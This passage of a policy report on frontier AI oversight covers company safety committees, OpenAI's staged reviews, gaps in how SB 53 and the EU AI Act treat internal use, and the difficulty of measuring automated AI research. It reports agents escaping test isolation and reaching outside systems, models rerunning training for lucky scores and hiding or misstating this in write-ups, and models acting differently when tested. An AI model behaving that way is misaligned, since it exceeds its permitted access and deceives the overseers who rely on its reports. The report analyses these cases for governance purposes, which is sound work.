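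Frequent releases also strain testing. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company revised the CB-2 threshold in August. The same company defined and revised the threshold, chose the tests and decided the result. A university laboratory has much less freedom with a virus, because federal guidelines sort pathogens into risk groups and a committee with outside members decides whether the precautions are sufficient.

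To Anthropic's credit, it published enough for outsiders to argue about the decision, and it strengthened its safeguards without waiting for CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that companies make many decisions in this grey area, and proposes intermediate levels based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. Such levels would make the decisions easier to follow, although the company would still be making them.

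### Who sits on the company committees

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some formal arrangement for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

| Company | Who examines the case | Who can overrule them | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee | System cards and some incident reports |
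| Anthropic | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | The board of directors | System cards, and risk reports with some parts removed |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils of senior staff | Presumably Google's senior management | Model cards and safety reports on some models |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the leadership can reject the group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which includes people from outside the company, oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release, so it is formally the strongest check in the table. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors, but it doesn't vote on individual models. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework names several councils that may approve the company's response to a dangerous capability,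 but doesn't explain what happens if they disagree.

When management ignores a purely advisory committee, its members can do little except complain or resign. In 2022 the outside AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations worked because they embarrassed the company in public, which is much harder for a committee of employees to do.

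### OpenAI's pause and its staged reviews

OpenAI had to rethink its internal reviews after two escapes in 2026. In July, a research model got around its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside board had to approve the test.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about a fifth as much computation as the work being monitored. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff would have to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

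In the second escape, on 20 September, an agent working on a search task exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the work for two and a half hours. If this was the most serious kind of alert, they took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two more barriers.

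In November, OpenAI described its current review process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release.

- **Research.** Models train without live internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet depend on a model's training to make it behave. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through the barriers.
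- **Staff use.** The model can now reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors would notice.
- **Release.** OpenAI runs more tests and looks again at warnings that came up during staff use. For the most capable models, outside organisations also do some testing.

OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. This is a useful improvement, but in September the long delay came before anyone gave the instruction. Monitors are now supposed to pause the work automatically when they detect internet access, which should help more.

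The reviews have already delayed products. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. It is less clear who has the final say at each stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions, so some could presumably go ahead without its review.

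The reviews are also largely voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, covers the company's released models but only some risks from models it uses internally. A court may fill part of that gap. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, and was seeking an order requiring safeguards.

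Outsiders have also gained some access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will work with the company. In September, chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers told NPR that the actual arrangement is much narrower (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

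### Whether to extend the boards to AI

The best argument for using existing research ethics boards is that they already have staff, forms and regular meetings, and researchers are used to waiting for their approval. The United States has roughly 2,000 of these boards. A university can widen a board's remit, or set up a parallel panel as Stanford did, without a new law.

Finding the right expertise is a harder problem. The Common Rule requires an ethics board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Such a group could judge whether a study deceives chatbot users, but it would struggle to tell whether a training run might produce a model that hides its actions from monitors. It could invite an expert to advise, but would face the same shortage of independent experts as state regulators.

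Conflicts of interest are worse in companies than in universities. Most members of a university's review board work for the institution seeking the grant, but the Common Rule bars anyone with a conflicting interest in a project from helping to decide on it. A frontier developer that applied the same rule to its safety committee would probably have to exclude everyone who owned shares in the company, leaving very few members.

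Ethics boards also disagree with one another, even about routine work. In a study published in 2006, Lee Green and colleagues sought approval for the same low-risk observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals. Federal rules now generally require a study at several American sites to use a single board, which prevents contradictory decisions but doesn't make that board's decision more reliable.

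Those boards applied the same regulation to a familiar kind of study. AI boards would have no agreed regulation and little experience, so they would probably disagree even more. Disagreement matters more for a board that can stop a project than for a panel like Stanford's, which mainly asks researchers to improve their plans. Developers might also favour lenient boards, as well as lenient certifiers.

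Extending the existing system is still worthwhile for universities, because funding gives the boards leverage and most projects are small enough for a few academics to understand. Frontier developers can learn more from biosafety committees' procedures than from their members. Without waiting for a law, a developer could add two outsiders to its safety committee and publish the minutes with trade secrets and security details removed. It would be much harder to persuade the company to let those outsiders stop a release that competitors were about to match.

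## Capabilities that current standards and reviews miss

Outside members of a safety committee can examine a model only if the company is required to submit it to them. Under most AI rules, that requirement applies when the model is released to the public or enters the market. Developers usually start using their strongest models internally well before then, and there are no standards for some of the work those models do, especially AI research.

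### Models in use before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before, or without, public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Employees may also get a version that the public never sees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's code, change it and start training runs. The agent whose escape led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026 was a research model, not a product.

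The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a frontier model, which the bill defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing the model with outsiders who mainly help to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. SB 53 does place some duties on internal use. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

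SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", so a developer could treat a model that 200 engineers use every day as still being tested. The developer can replace the quarterly timetable for its risk summaries with "another reasonable schedule" that it sets. The state doesn't automatically get the underlying test results, and the public can't request the summaries because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices something alarming while using the model may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

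Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But it treats a system as in service when a company supplies it for its "own use", and under one of the Act's recitals (its explanatory opening paragraphs), a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would bring most internal models under the Act, since employees normally use them with tools and other software attached. A company could still contest this reading, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself.

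Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept more obligations. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls evaluations integral "along the entire model lifecycle". According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories run lighter evaluations at set trigger points and reassess their framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market. The Code also ties its detailed Model Reports to market placement. For a model that never leaves the company, Kwon and Casper expect the Commission to see mainly the framework, which describes the company's procedures in general terms.

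Gradual change is hard to catch under either law. A developer might give an internal agent one new permission a week, so that it can read code in the first week, start training runs in the eighth and edit the monitoring software in the twelfth. The developer decides whether each change is important enough to report, and a quarterly summary could arrive after the agent already has all twelve permissions.

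So it is unclear under either law whether internal use triggers coverage. Kwon and Casper also point out that regulators often need to know what a company is running before they have the authority to ask, and an internal model has no customers, reviews or complaints from which they could find out.

### Measuring automated AI research

A model that can do AI research could help build a better model, which would then do the research faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and companies would probably start it internally.

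In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which directly tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training down. At similar training times, it achieved 15 per cent. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

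Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

Other evidence suggests that AI already speeds up research considerably when people direct it. METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic, concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. However, METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most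 informative.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026). All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction saw only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate, presumably METR's, of how much AI is speeding up one company's research. If it is METR's, an influential forecast depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't inspect.

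These results are compatible because Epoch AI tested whether a model could complete a research project alone, while METR estimated how much faster a company progresses when people and models work together. But a standard would have to choose what to measure, and the result would depend on that choice.

### No unit, no limit and no reviewer

The size of a speed-up depends on whether it is measured for one task or for the whole project. If programming takes 40 per cent of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, a project that took 100 days now takes 64. The programmers can truthfully report a tenfold speed-up, and their manager can truthfully report one of about 1.6 times. Even if programming took no time at all, the project would go only about 1.7 times faster.

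METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on this measure with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A legal limit of 33 hours based on METR's measure could therefore correspond to one hour in OpenAI's data.

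METR has tried to make its measurements more realistic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks depend on judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI has instead divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. It calls the list a first attempt, and a committee that wanted a single score would still have to decide how much each task matters.

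Agreeing on a limit is even harder. Pistillo quotes developers' own thresholds, such as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" or to cause "dramatic acceleration". The first is fairly concrete, but the second has no number, and adding one might not settle whether a developer had reached it. If the limit were a doubling of progress, Anthropic could be well below or well above it, because METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3.

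No law gives anyone the job of deciding. The EU Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but signatories set their own risk tiers. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes unsupervised or escaping control. Halving the time needed to build a model's successor would not by itself meet that definition. The NSA's classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities. METR conducted its review at Anthropic by agreement, and a company that disliked the conclusion could decline the next review.

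### Certificates that depend on tests

Models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result. That undermines any certificate based on testing, because buyers can rely on a test result only if the product behaves the same way in use, as a bicycle helmet does.

A product that can detect a test can pass it without meeting the same standard in normal use. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, yet all had valid approvals. A stricter laboratory limit would not have exposed them. Researchers found the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and the EU later made road tests part of its approval process.

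Models that behave well only when tested could make an AI certificate much less reliable. Suppose a certifier tests 200 models, 20 of them dangerous, with a test that catches nine in ten dangerous models and passes every safe one. It issues 182 certificates, two of them (about 1 per cent) to dangerous models. If ten of the dangerous models behave well whenever anyone tests them, it issues 191 certificates, 11 of them (nearly 6 per cent) to dangerous models. Repeating the test may catch the one that passed by chance, but it won't catch the ten that behave well under testing. AIUC-1, the insurance-backed standard for agents, has this limitation despite its quarterly retests.

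Ordinary test preparation also distorts results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares it to coaching a pupil for a school exam, and adds that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. A certifier can write new questions, but they don't stay new for long. While Epoch AI was finishing its research test, developers released models whose training data probably included the human-written paper. GPT-6 Astra then got the best score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without disclosing that it had done so.

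Misleading write-ups like these also matter for certifiers, because developers increasingly use models to run tests and summarise the results. An auditor who accepts an AI-written report without checking the logs may certify a system based on a lucky run.

A certificate based on testing can identify the product, the checker and the penalty, but it leaves the third coverage question unanswered because nobody can be sure whether the test measured the model's normal behaviour. Certifiers could follow the example of road tests and add records from real use, including the developer's own use before release. These records would help most with common failures. If a model would do something disastrous only once in a year of use, the records would probably show it too late.

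### Five years and seven weeks

ISO normally reviews a standard at least once every five years. On that schedule, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, comes up for review in 2028. The AI Futures Project expects models to have replaced the best AI researchers before then. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis ("Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon", November 2026). At that rate, it would release about 150 between five-yearly reviews.

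The comparison is a little unfair, because ISO committees can start a revision early, some releases are minor variants, and a rule about keeping records doesn't go out of date with each new model. But lists of dangerous abilities, test questions, numerical thresholds and assumptions about who can afford an ability do go out of date. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of using AI of a given ability fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024. A standard written in 2022 might reasonably have ignored amateurs who could not pay $2,800 for a task, but at that rate the same task would have cost them less than $10 two years later.

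There are several ways to update rules faster, each with a cost.

| Remedy | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Living document | The online repository for *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* | Buyers and courts may not know which version applied, and a few editors replace a wide vote |
| Profile, which adapts a general framework to one technology | NIST's generative AI profile | It inherits the framework's gaps, and this one took 18 months to follow |
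| Pre-standard, which needs less agreement | ISO/IEC's TS 8200 on controllability | Fewer experts and countries stand behind it, and it carries no presumption of conformity |
| Expiry date | ISO's "publicly available specifications", which last six years at most | Protection lapses if nobody renews it in time |
| Delegated power, which lets officials change a rule without a new law | The Commission's power to amend the 10^25 threshold | Officials gain discretion, companies lose certainty, and the power may go unused |

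Expiry dates are riskier in laws than in technical documents. A 2015 US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. A developer that disliked a temporary AI law would only have to block its renewal to end it.

Delegated powers can be narrow. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, but must withdraw that permission if the federal rule becomes less strict than the state's. This power doesn't cover the definition of a frontier model.

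Vaccine regulators approve the way a manufacturer makes its flu vaccine, then use a shorter procedure to update the virus strains each year. An AI standard could likewise keep its rules on independence, records and access in a document that rarely changes, and put its tests and thresholds in an annex that expires after six months. Companies would then direct most of their lobbying at the annex. Regulators would also need skilled staff to rewrite it twice a year, whereas flu experts can rely on a worldwide network of laboratories that track the virus.

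### Extend the old institutions or build new ones

People who prefer to build on existing law and standards worry about locking in early mistakes. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, opposes a central government regulator for practical and political reasons. He thinks existing law suits driverless cars, robots and drones reasonably well. For frontier models he prefers competing private certifiers, partly because he thinks official standards-setting is also too slow. Singer and his co-writers don't oppose new institutions but share the worry about locking in bad rules.

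The American compute threshold supports this side's argument. Officials chose it in 2023 with little other information, and it is still in use after the order that introduced it ended because three states copied it into law. A new agency would build staff, budgets and legal precedents around its founders' initial beliefs.

The opposing view is that some body should have the power to stop the release of models with new abilities. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights, and would ban the release of models whose developers did not comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants binding federal standards and audits, and Microsoft wants mandatory government testing before release. Mowshowitz thinks fully automated AI research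 would probably end in catastrophe, and writes that "we could stop the labs".

Supporters of this view can point out that delay is also risky. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would start about 18 months after Congress passed it, so if the 2027 forecasts are right, a legislature that waits for conclusive evidence will get its regulator too late. Most existing bodies can't take on the work because they have neither the legal power to enter a developer's offices nor the staff to send.

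However, a power to stop releases would not close the first two gaps described here. Kwon and Casper note that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model internally for years without the ban applying. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would fit the problem better if the law defined "use".

Those who favour existing institutions should reconsider if outside reviewers with full access confirm METR's figure and it keeps rising, or if an internal model causes serious harm that the summaries to California never mentioned. Ball has already moved some way, writing in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that automating AI research changes the field enough to merit "targeted policy action". Those who want a new regulator should reconsider if models keep failing tests like Epoch AI's while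 spending on them grows, or if the EU's AI Office uses its present powers to find a dangerous model and make the developer fix it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks of easily checked tasks can't settle how close full automation is, so both sides would need evidence from longer, less tidy projects.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compares 24 countries and suggests that most are relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study, produced for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based organisation, used only public information, so it may have missed confidential work. Still, a government could give an existing agency a time-limited power to inspect internal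 models sooner than it could set up a new agency, and it would need to hire much the same experts either way.
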